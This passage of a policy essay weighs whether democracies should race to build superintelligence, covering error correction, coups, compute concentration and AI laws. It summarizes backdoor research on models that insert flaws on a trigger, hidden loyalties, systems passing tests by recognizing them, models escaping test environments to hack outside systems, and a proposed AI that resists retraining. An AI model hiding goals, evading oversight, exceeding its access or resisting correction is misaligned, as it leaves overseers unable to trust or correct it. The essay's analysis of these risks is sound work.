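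China removed lead from gasoline much faster. Beijing switched in 1997 and the rest of the country by 2000. China had the advantage of starting late, when the science was settled and refineries elsewhere had shown how to make gasoline without lead, but its example shows that a dictatorship can act quickly on an error that it recognizes and has no reason to deny.

Dictatorships have also reversed far larger policies. In 1978, farmers in the Chinese village of Xiaogang secretly divided their collective's land into family plots. Harvests rose, sympathetic officials let the practice spread from one province to another, and within about six years family farming had replaced collective farming almost everywhere. This is an excellent example of Lindblom's approach of trying a policy on a small scale and then extending it. But the reform began only after Mao's death, some twenty years after collectivization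 and at least sixteen after the famine.

China ended its zero-COVID policy even faster. Protests broke out in several cities in late November 2022, and within a few weeks the government had dropped most of its restrictions. It could have reversed the policy at any time, but it did so only after nearly three years in which criticism was risky, and it had not prepared the hospitals or vaccinated enough of the elderly. Many outside estimates put the deaths that winter at more than a million.

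Overall, the evidence favors democracies, most clearly when an error is sudden and visible, as famine is. Their advantage is much smaller when the harm is slow or an industry controls most of the research.

### Errors in AI that people can and cannot see

Many errors in AI meet all four conditions. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andrew Hall describes one that his research group found in Japan. AI models were advising left-wing voters to support the Japanese Communist Party, apparently because the models could read plenty of material on the party's website but very little from established newspapers. Researchers outside the companies could see the problem and publish their findings, the developers could fix it, and Japan would hold more elections.

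Superintelligence makes each condition harder to meet, beginning with the need to see the error. People can sometimes check work they couldn't have done themselves, for example by having a computer verify every line of a proof. But nobody can check in the same way whether an economic plan will turn out well in thirty years, and testers would find no fault in a system that behaved well only because it recognized the test. Some faults appear only in use. Hall's group found that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) were more likely to adopt the persona of an aggrieved Marxist after repetitive, grinding work. A short test before release would probably have missed that.

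Reporting is harder because, while a model is still private, only its developer's staff and a few invited testers can notice what is wrong with it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Journalists exposed the practice and OpenAI abandoned it within days, but until then departing employees had been under pressure to stay silent about everything else as well. Hall also points out that if citizens come to rely on AI agents to deal with government, someone will eventually ask an agent to file a complaint against the company that runs it, and the company can alter the agent whenever it likes.

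A government's power to reverse a mistake depends partly on what people have done since making it. Nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Shutting off River Bend today would disrupt little for the public. If hospitals, banks and the army came to run on the models there, a judge would have good reason to hesitate before shutting it off. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described this as a general dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has often become difficult to change.

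Loss of control removes the third condition. A parliament could discover the error, debate it freely and vote by a large majority to switch the system off, and the vote would have no effect.

### Errors that nobody can learn from

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risks as those that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People deal with most dangers by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom argued that this can't work for existential risks because nobody gets a second attempt. People would have to foresee the danger and act before experiencing it, which might require great sacrifices.

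A good record of correcting ordinary errors offers little protection against errors a society cannot survive. Suppose a society learns perfectly from every mistake it survives, but each major new technology carries a 1 percent chance of destroying it. After fifty such technologies, the chance that it has been destroyed is about 39 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If AI produced those fifty technologies in ten years rather than a hundred, the society would have less time to reduce the risk from each one.

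Deutsch is more hopeful than Bostrom. In a debate with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (Deutsch and Rees, 2015), he argued that all problems come from a lack of knowledge. Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics, and warned of catastrophic risks. They could both be right, because even if the right knowledge can solve any problem, someone has to find it before a catastrophe happens, and politicians have to act on it.

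At least once, researchers have used theory to reveal a mistake well before it caused the most damage, as Deutsch recommends. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most spray cans containing them in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

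But the chemistry was simple enough for other laboratories to check, industry could develop substitutes, and the damage built up slowly. Governments still needed thirteen years to get from the prediction to the treaty. Experts on superintelligence have no theory that is as widely accepted, and governments may have less than thirteen years to act.

### Elections in a fast decade

In their Forethought paper on the intelligence explosion, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, but they estimate that AI research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year once it matches human effort.

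To show what this might be like, they imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the Manhattan Project starts. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a course with "far more risks".

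People and their institutions would not speed up along with technology. If they did, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to living through the past century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the usual pace, a four-year term would contain forty years of technological change, as if voters had chosen a government in 1985 and had to wait until 2025 to judge it.

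Research on harm would probably lag as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, and less in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. Finding out how a new technology affects children or an ecosystem usually requires observing them over time. New products could therefore multiply much faster than evidence about their effects.

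Forethought does not argue that rapid progress is worse overall. A cure that arrives ten years early saves many lives, and every slow correction in this section had victims whom a faster one would have helped. If progress is much slower than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, ordinary institutions will have more time to cope. But defenders of a race can't easily rely on that, because slower progress would also make it much harder to turn a lead of a few months into a decisive advantage.

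### Using AI to speed up the institutions

The most hopeful reply is that AI could also make democracy faster and wiser. Hall's version is "political superintelligence", meaning tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see reality more clearly, understand trade-offs, contest power and act more effectively. He compares AI to the printing press, which made information easier to obtain, and AI could make that information easier to analyze.

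An automated delegate could read the minutes of every council meeting, warn a citizen about decisions that affect her, submit comments on proposed rules and track what her representative does between elections. Hall cites James Snyder and David Strömberg's research on American newspapers, which found that voters with more local coverage knew more about their candidates and had harder-working representatives. If AI had a similar effect, it would help people see errors and report them, which are the first two conditions for correction. It might have drawn attention to India's chronic hunger, which was never secret but seldom made the news.

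Hall's own experiments show some of the obstacles. In one, an AI gave sensible advice on shareholder votes, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed it. In another, he asked a group of agents to govern themselves, and their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they got almost nothing done. He also expects AI companies to move very quickly while government struggles to catch up, possibly for a substantial period. He estimates that society took about two centuries to adjust to the printing press, and he doubts that we can wait that long again.

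Even if Hall solves these problems, some parts of democracy will stay slow. Suppose that correcting a bad policy takes 24 months: 18 to gather evidence and draft a new law, and 6 for the hearings, votes and appeals that people have to conduct themselves. If AI does the research and drafting ten times as fast, correction takes 7.8 months (1.8 + 6), about a third of the time. But if technology also moves ten times as fast, it will change as much in those 7.8 months as it now does in 78. Relative to the technology, the improved institutions would be more than three times slower than the ones we have.

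Governments could close the gap by removing people from the remaining steps. Hall recognizes that AI government loses its speed if a human has to approve every decision, so he wants to keep human oversight for the most important decisions, such as the release of a powerful new model, and relax it elsewhere. Relaxing oversight seems sensible for filing paperwork. For an appeal or an election, having people decide matters more than speed, because Popper wanted to protect their power to dismiss their rulers. Forethought expects AI advisers to help significantly, but to be limited by the speed of human brains and official schedules.

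Some of these tools exist today, so governments can start using them before any take-off. That is the strongest part of Hall's case, and Forethought recommends much the same. But adopting them would take time, which a race tends to use up.

### Building quickly and deploying slowly

Error correction works best when people introduce a technology in stages, watch what happens and keep the means to withdraw it. This conflicts with deploying frontier compute as fast as possible. If a government takes two years to notice and reverse a mistake, and the compute in use grows 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales suggest it might, compute will grow more than sixfold in that time (2.5²). If it grew 1.5-fold a year, it would a little more than double (1.5²). Harm doesn't always rise in proportion to compute, but the number of people and businesses that depend on a system generally will.

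Defenders of the race can answer that building data centers is different from deploying models. A country could build a hundred data centers, use them first to test its models, and release those models with great care. Deutsch's advice to make mistakes quickly in the laboratory supports this argument, as does Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the American lead for a six-month stop.

Building quickly but deploying slowly is difficult because somebody has to pay for the idle capacity. At the Carnegie Endowment model's price of about $550 million per 100 megawatts, keeping 100 gigawatts out of commercial use for a year would cost around $550 billion, and probably more, because the chips would age in the meantime. Safety tests could use some of the machines but would earn no revenue. This is what Popper meant about powerful interests coming to depend on the success of a plan. A government that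 chose this approach would have to pay for the idle capacity itself or make its companies pay, and it would have to decide which before the data centers were full.

Another defense of moving quickly is that slowing down at home would not slow China, whose government would have more trouble admitting its mistakes. This is a serious reason to care who leads, but it applies most to errors that unfold over years, such as bad economic policies or abusive policing, because a free press and elections have time to work. It applies much less to a sudden loss of control, which American voters would have no more chance to correct than Chinese citizens would.

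## Whether the winners would stay answerable to voters

Elections and courts can correct a government's mistakes with superintelligence only if whoever controls it still has to obey them. Michael Dickens's *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that nobody could make them obey, even if a democracy built the system first and it did exactly what its operators wanted. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

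Dickens imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develops the first superintelligence and that the head of the program decides to take power. The president can send the army to seize the data centers, but the system defeats the army. Congress can order the agency to hand over the system, but the agency can refuse, and Congress has even fewer ways than the president to force it. Democracy would then last only as long as the person in charge allowed it. None of this depends on where the data centers are, so Dickens concludes that a democracy and a totalitarian state would both, by default, end in a worldwide dictatorship.

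Supporters of the race have trouble dismissing this story, because step 3 requires superintelligence to be about that powerful. A system that could disarm China could probably also stop the police from arresting its operator. Arguments that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage therefore weaken the case that voters would control it.

The two contests do differ in one way that favors democracy, since American police can shut off a site like River Bend and China can't. A reader who commented on Dickens's essay similarly argues that a data center full of artificial geniuses would still rely on the country around it for energy and staff. These checks stop working once the same AI system also guards the site and runs the power plant.

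Another commenter expects a messy struggle rather than a dictatorship. Dozens of developers in rival countries are competing, so it may be that none ever gets far enough ahead. American military superiority didn't produce stable governments in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. Nuclear weapons didn't lead to totalitarian rule, and insiders often leak, sabotage or defect when their leaders grab power illegitimately. The point about insiders is probably the best, but it assumes that a power grab needs insiders. The Vietnam comparison has the same weakness, since the United States depended on soldiers and local allies who could give up or change sides.

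Dickens sees two possible ways to avoid this outcome. One is slow progress in which many people control AI at every stage, and no new generation is strong enough to overpower all the copies of the one before. This would be hard to achieve, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a developer's strength is its compute multiplied by its model's effectiveness per chip. A developer with a quarter of the world's compute, as Google had at the end of 2025, would equal everyone else combined once its newest model was three times as effective per chip as theirs (0.25 × 3 = 0.75). Spreading AI widely would also make misuse easier, and Dickens thinks it is probably not worth the added risk.

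The other solution is to build a superintelligence that protects democracy and refuses any order to violate people's civil liberties. Its makers would have to design it this way while they were still subject to the law. It would also have to resist retraining, since a would-be dictator would try that first. But then nobody could correct a mistake in the original design, and the ability to correct mistakes is the main reason to prefer democratic institutions.

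### Coups with few conspirators

Coups usually need a lot of people. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens got in their way, many of the soldiers were slow to act, and within hours lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law.

Each additional participant makes a plot more likely to be exposed. If each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others, a plot with five participants has a 77 percent chance of staying secret, while a plot with a hundred has a 0.6 percent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰). In a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could reduce the number of participants a plot needs.

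A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The researchers propose that AI in government should have to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one set of corrupted machines wouldn't be enough to carry out a coup. But the people involved in a coup seldom all see it as one. Yoon claimed to be using his constitutional powers, and a model would have had to decide within minutes whether he was right.

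The people who build AI could also give it a hidden loyalty. Military robots might pass every test, enter service and then obey the developer's chief executive. If AI systems were by then doing most of the design work on their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. The proposed safeguards are independent audits of the models and their training data, and security strict enough that nobody can tamper with a model unnoticed.

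Experiments show both the danger of hidden behavior in models and the value of audits. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. The following year, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's parameters and training data. Outside auditors therefore need far more access than ordinary customers get. But Marks's teams knew there was something to look for, and the model was much less capable than the systems in Davidson's scenario.

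In the third route, a few executives or officials could have sole use of a system far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and persuasion, and use it to gain power step by step. This could happen even if the system were not disloyal. Davidson and his colleagues therefore want developers to share their most capable systems with several parties that can check one another, such as other branches of government. Sharing conflicts with other precautions, because a developer that keeps a dangerous model private to stop criminals or Chinese spies from getting it also gives its own leaders exclusive access. Letting a congressional committee and a few outside laboratories use the model would be a reasonable compromise, though each new user makes theft a little easier.

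A successful coup plotter might not stay in charge for long. He would have to trust the AI that carried out the coup, with few people left to check it. If the AI had aims of its own, he would have made loss of control much easier.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Several of these safeguards depend on a company telling a government what its AI will not do. Anthropic tried this in 2026.

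The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's opinion, Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

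President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), called the record behind these actions "slim" and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and denied it due process. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported the ruling on August 28.

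A Pentagon official insisted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* that Anthropic was still a designated risk. Hegseth had also used a 2018 law on supply chain security, and challenges under that law go to a different court, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. That court ruled for the Pentagon 2–1 on September 25.

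*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the majority's reasons, which matter for anyone who hopes that AI will refuse bad orders. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an operation abroad. They rejected the claim that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its views on regulation. They wrote that balancing the technology's risks was up to "the President and the Secretary of War".

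Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

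There is a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters elect the president and Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, while nobody elected Amodei. If a supplier could veto lawful military operations, a private company would be making defense policy. But "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is outdated. Congress wrote most American surveillance law when reading millions of people's messages would have required a huge number of analysts. Until Congress updates that law, a supplier's contract may be the only rule that prohibits using AI to do it.

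Anthropic's refusal did little to check the government. The company kept its models out of uses it objected to, but a competitor that accepts the Pentagon's terms can replace it, and every supplier now knows what may happen if it refuses. A model that would refuse to help with a coup also sometimes refuses its users, and the D.C. Circuit treated a model's refusals as part of the reason for excluding it. Davidson's safeguard would be much safer for suppliers if Congress required it, because the government could hardly treat a company as a supply risk for obeying the law.

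The courts partly worked as a check. A judge appointed for life ruled against the president, and the company could argue its case in public, which a Chinese company in the same position could not have done. But the dispute over the designation has already lasted nine months, and on most tests American AI models are less than nine months ahead of Chinese ones.

### Superintelligence for everyone, on a company's computers

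Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, offers a different protection against concentrated power. In an August 2026 manifesto, he promised to distribute superintelligence widely and let every person direct it. He worried mainly that an imbalance of power between individuals and the government could lead to a totalitarian state.

In *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, the law professor Goodman (2026) replies that the promise leaves out the layer of the technology that Meta and its rivals own. A personal agent runs in a data center whose owner decides who gets how much computing, at what price and for what purpose. Goodman considers this control as powerful a tool of domination as the secret parameters of the best models, which Zuckerberg criticizes. Zuckerberg admits that compute will always be scarce. He proposes that the companies build more of it and commit the "significant majority"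 to people's own goals, but the companies would still decide how to divide it.

Even a generous division of compute would leave power very unequal. Suppose a company with five million H100-equivalents split 60 percent of them equally among three billion users. Each user would get a thousandth of a chip, or about 86 seconds of one chip's work a day. The company would keep two million chips and could use them all on a single task. Users could in principle combine their shares, but only on the company's machines.

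The owner could also use access to pressure people. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that once businesses depend on AI, a developer could punish one by cutting it off or quietly giving it a worse model. The business would find it hard to prove that the developer had handicapped its AI agents. Voters can't remove the people who make such decisions, and in Meta's case neither can the other shareholders, because Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes.

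Goodman proposes to treat compute more like a telephone network. Where access is a bottleneck, the law would require owners to serve customers without discrimination and to disclose how much capacity they control, who gets it and at what price. The public would also have some computing capacity of its own, for instance through "civic compute credits" that data center builders set aside for nonprofits, universities and local governments, as American cable companies once had to set aside channels.

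These rules would make it harder for a company to deny computing to a competitor or a critic. They would do less to close the gap in computing power. If the law reserved 5 percent of a 250-megawatt site for the public, that would provide roughly 8,000 chips, enough for useful research but far too few to train a leading model. A duty to serve everyone could also backfire if lawmakers extended it from computers to models, because a developer would then lose the right to refuse a government. In one case Carvalho describes, advanced AI becomes cheap enough to run anywhere. Regulating the giants would then matter less because their threats to cut people off would lose most of their force, though companies that sell popular applications might still gain a great deal of political influence.

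### Governments that no longer need their people

Voters could lose their power even if nobody staged a coup and every company obeyed the law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens both because citizens vote and because governments need them to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run offices and courts. AI could do all of this work, which would leave the vote as the only reason for governments to serve their citizens.

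The US federal government gets about five-sixths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes. Most of that is tax on people's pay, so a government that neglects its workers' health and education eventually has less to spend. If AI companies' profits replaced wages as the main source of revenue, the government would have more reason to please the companies. Carvalho expects the government and the companies to strike a bargain that gives the companies a say in what the government pays for.

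Carvalho, an Oxford economist, takes this to an extreme that he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome. European elites extended the vote and built welfare states partly because strikes and riots could stop their factories. Owners with robots would no longer need to fear strikes. A rich family that owns a car factory today sells cars, pays taxes and uses what is left to hire cooks and gardeners. It could instead convert the factory to make robots that cook, farm and build for the family. There would then be no sales or wages to tax. Medieval lords were brutal but needed peasants, whereas the family would have few reasons to care whether anyone else was healthy or educated.

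The race would speed this up. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a country that keeps people in its army and ministries may fall behind one that gives their jobs to AI. Carvalho expects governments to exempt AI companies from planning, energy and data laws for fear of China, then to finance them, limit competition among them and guard their secrets, until the state and the industry are hard to tell apart. Winning could require a country to change its institutions, which Step 4 treats as fixed.

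Oil offers a partial test of the theory, because governments funded by oil don't need to tax their people much. Kulveit and colleagues cite the "rentier states" of the Middle East, where rulers can buy loyalty with oil money and hear less from citizens. But comparing oil states with others may mislead, since many were undemocratic before they found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time in a 2011 study and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. On this evidence, losing the need for taxpayers makes it harder for a country to become democratic, but doesn't reliably destroy an established democracy. But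 oil states still need human soldiers and police, so they only show what happens when one kind of dependence is removed.

The treatment of retired people is another reason for doubt. They do little paid work and no military service, yet democracies treat them well because they vote in large numbers. Votes alone may therefore give people considerable power. But pensioners, unlike a whole population out of work, also have allies with economic power, because most workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves.

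*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because people who are losing their incomes can still vote out a government, block a data center or stop buying what AI companies sell, and any of these could slow the technology. Carvalho himself thinks output might collapse rather than soar. The slow route is therefore less certain than the argument for it suggests, but it would be hard to reverse, because each step would weaken the people who might object to the next one.

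### How monitors rate American democracy

The United States has most of the compute, so the argument that democracies should win the race depends, for now, on whether the United States should win it. Two organizations that rate every country lowered the US rating in 2026.

In its *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, downgraded the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy, which holds real elections but has weaker checks on the government. The country had been a liberal democracy in V-Dem's data for about fifty years. Its score fell by about a quarter in a year, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, recorded a much smaller decline. *Freedom in the World 2026* lowered the country's score by three points to 81 out of 100 and still rated it "Free".

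The methods help explain the difference. Freedom House's analysts answer 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, giving up to four points for each, and outside experts review the scores. V-Dem surveys thousands of scholars, usually at least five for each question about a country, and uses a statistical model to adjust for how strict each rater is. V-Dem then combines a score for elections and the freedoms they require (E) with one for legal equality and checks on the executive (L). The formula is 0.25E + 0.25L + 0.5EL. Because the last term multiplies the two scores, weak checks also reduce the credit a country gets for its elections. If E stays at 0.8 while L falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the total falls by about a quarter, from 0.785 to 0.59.

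Something like this happened in the United States. V-Dem found that elections had changed little but Congress had become much less of a check on the president. For step 4, this is more worrying than a decline in elections, because a coup or a secret military AI program could do damage between elections, when only Congress, the courts and the press can intervene.

Critics doubt that expert ratings are very reliable. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little worldwide decline in democracy, and that the experts might have become gloomier. Researchers connected with V-Dem tested for such a change in the experts' outlook and found little evidence of it. American academics also lean heavily left, which could make them harsher on a Republican president. By contrast, some critics say Freedom House used to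 be too kind to the United States and its allies.

The two organizations agree on the direction of the change but disagree widely about its size. Their agreement is some evidence, though both rely on experts who read much the same news. Both ratings cover 2025, so neither reflects the rulings on Anthropic or the congressional elections of November 2026. The president's party could still lose those elections, and that possibility is close to what Popper meant by democracy. Even on V-Dem's figures, the United States remains far more democratic than China. But anyone who supports the race because American institutions correct errors should want evidence that those institutions will still be as strong when superintelligence arrives, and the recent trend weakens that evidence.

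### People with no vote in Washington

About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States. Even if American voters kept perfect control of superintelligence, the other 96 percent would have no say over a system that might determine their security and incomes. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that they already have little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

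Other democracies would be better off under an American lead than China's neighbors would be under a Chinese one, and many would prefer an American lead. They could still end up very dependent on the United States. Carvalho thinks a country that relied on American AI for much of its work would be vulnerable to the equivalent of a national strike ordered from abroad. Its government would lose income tax revenue as people lost their jobs, while the American companies whose AI replaced them could book their profits in tax havens.

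Forethought expects that these "middle powers", which include Britain, the larger European democracies, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, will by default fall so far behind that the United States might produce, say, 99 percent of the world's output. It advises them to offer the help the United States needs to beat China, and to ask in return for the same access to the best AI that American companies and armed forces get. It doesn't recommend that they build their own leading models, because they would struggle to catch up.

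Access to American AI might be enough to keep other countries prosperous. AI creates value only in combination with factories, skilled people, brands and suppliers, most of which are outside the United States. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If AI companies kept a fifth of the gains and the rest were divided among countries in proportion to their current output, other countries would receive about 60 percent (0.8 × 0.75). This estimate would be too high if American AI and robots could also replace the foreign factories and skilled people.

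Middle powers could secure access to American AI by hosting data centers for American developers, using AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive, and buying large stakes in the companies. Hosting also appeals to the developers because a company with data centers abroad is harder for its own government to bully, as Anthropic's dispute with the US government suggests. Later, allies could demand the means to disable American data centers if the US government broke its commitments.

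The plan's main weakness is the threat that backs it up. Forethought says middle powers need a credible alternative, and the only one is China. If Washington refused them access, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to Beijing instead. A coalition of democracies that depends on that threat is much less solid than the one Amodei or the Carnegie researchers have in mind. Taiwan, which makes the most important chips, could hardly make the threat, because it relies on the United States for defense against China.

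If bargaining fails, Forethought suggests a second stage, in which middle powers insist that superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked. But the limit would hold only if Americans could never retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one without it, and Forethought admits that Americans might think it insane to hand over so much power to AI. Foreign inspectors would have to check the training and also be sure that no combination of people and machines could ever overpower the system. Middle powers would have to press for this early, because they lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead.

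Forethought lists reasons why the rest of the world should want middle powers to succeed. If the United States dominated every other country and its political system then failed, no free country would be left to put it right. Several middle powers look like sturdier democracies than the United States, and they could press both Washington and Beijing to slow down. But more independent powers could mean more wars, more competitors in the race, and more governments that have to agree before anyone can ban a dangerous weapon.

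Middle powers also may not act together, as a reader of Forethought's advice points out. The Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, could get good terms from Washington on its own. A country with little that Washington needs would do better in a bloc, but countries like the Netherlands have the least reason to join one.

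## What democratic bodies have decided about AI so far

Supporters of the race assume that a democracy with the most advanced AI would use it as its citizens wished. Governments and voters have now made enough decisions about AI to check that assumption. A country can host an AI industry without shaping it, much as a town can host a factory and have no say in what it makes. Four tests help to tell the two apart:

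1. Can the institution see what developers are doing, including with models they haven't released?
2. Can it bind them, so that breaking a rule costs more than following it?
3. Can it stop a deployment, or reverse one?
4. Can voters change the decision?

The first three overlap with the conditions for correcting an error. The fourth is needed because an official whom nobody could remove might still pass the first three, and Popper cared most about the power to remove officials.

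### A promise at the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company's staff should monitor what its models can do, whether they are aligned and whether they break into other people's computers. A second internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

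The design is sensible, but every report goes to the company's own board, and no public official has a right to see one. At Meta, Zuckerberg also controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the board. The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord therefore fails the first three tests. Voters could replace the president, but the accord would give his successor no power over the companies.

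The signatories disagreed about the accord's significance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. The accord leaves room for later laws. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so federal documents may now use the term for ordinary chatbots.

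The public has learned about the worst failures mainly from the companies and from journalists. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment and into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. On the day of the signing, during OpenAI's developer conference, *The New York Times* reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. A free press can expose many such failures, but it depends on insiders who are willing to talk.

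### What the binding laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives the state some information about what AI developers do. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A trillion-parameter model trained on twenty trillion tokens of text would just qualify. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use only internally. The law also protects employees who report these risks.

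Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception counts if a model uses it to evade its developer's monitoring in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An incident in which a model got into another company's network during a test but hurt nobody would not clearly qualify, so the law might not have required anyone to report this year's best-known incidents.

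The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. By the Carnegie researchers' estimate, the owner of a 100-megawatt data center loses that much in about 16 hours of delay. A developer in a hurry might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to delay, although a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would also bring bad publicity.

SB 53 doesn't let California stop a release. The legislature had voted for that power in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. Both decisions were democratic, and Californians can elect people who would decide differently. But Californians make up only about a ninth of the American population, and their law covers models that people use around the world.

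The European Union's AI Act is much stronger than California's law. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model and require a company to withdraw it from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

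In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but left the duties on the largest models in place. European voters can change the law only slowly, because a revision must go through the Commission, the European Parliament and the national governments.

The Act counts against the claim that whoever deploys frontier compute fastest decides how AI affects freedom. The EU has little compute, yet it has more legal power over the leading models than the US government has chosen to take, because American developers want to keep their hundreds of millions of European customers. But that power is limited. A model withdrawn from Europe could still run in the United States, and a developer could use its best system privately there without selling it in Europe.

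American states could still lose the power to regulate AI. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, recounts that congressional Republicans tried in 2025 to bar states from doing so for ten years, but the Senate rejected the measure. The vote was 99 to 1.

### The ban that voters like and Congress hasn't passed

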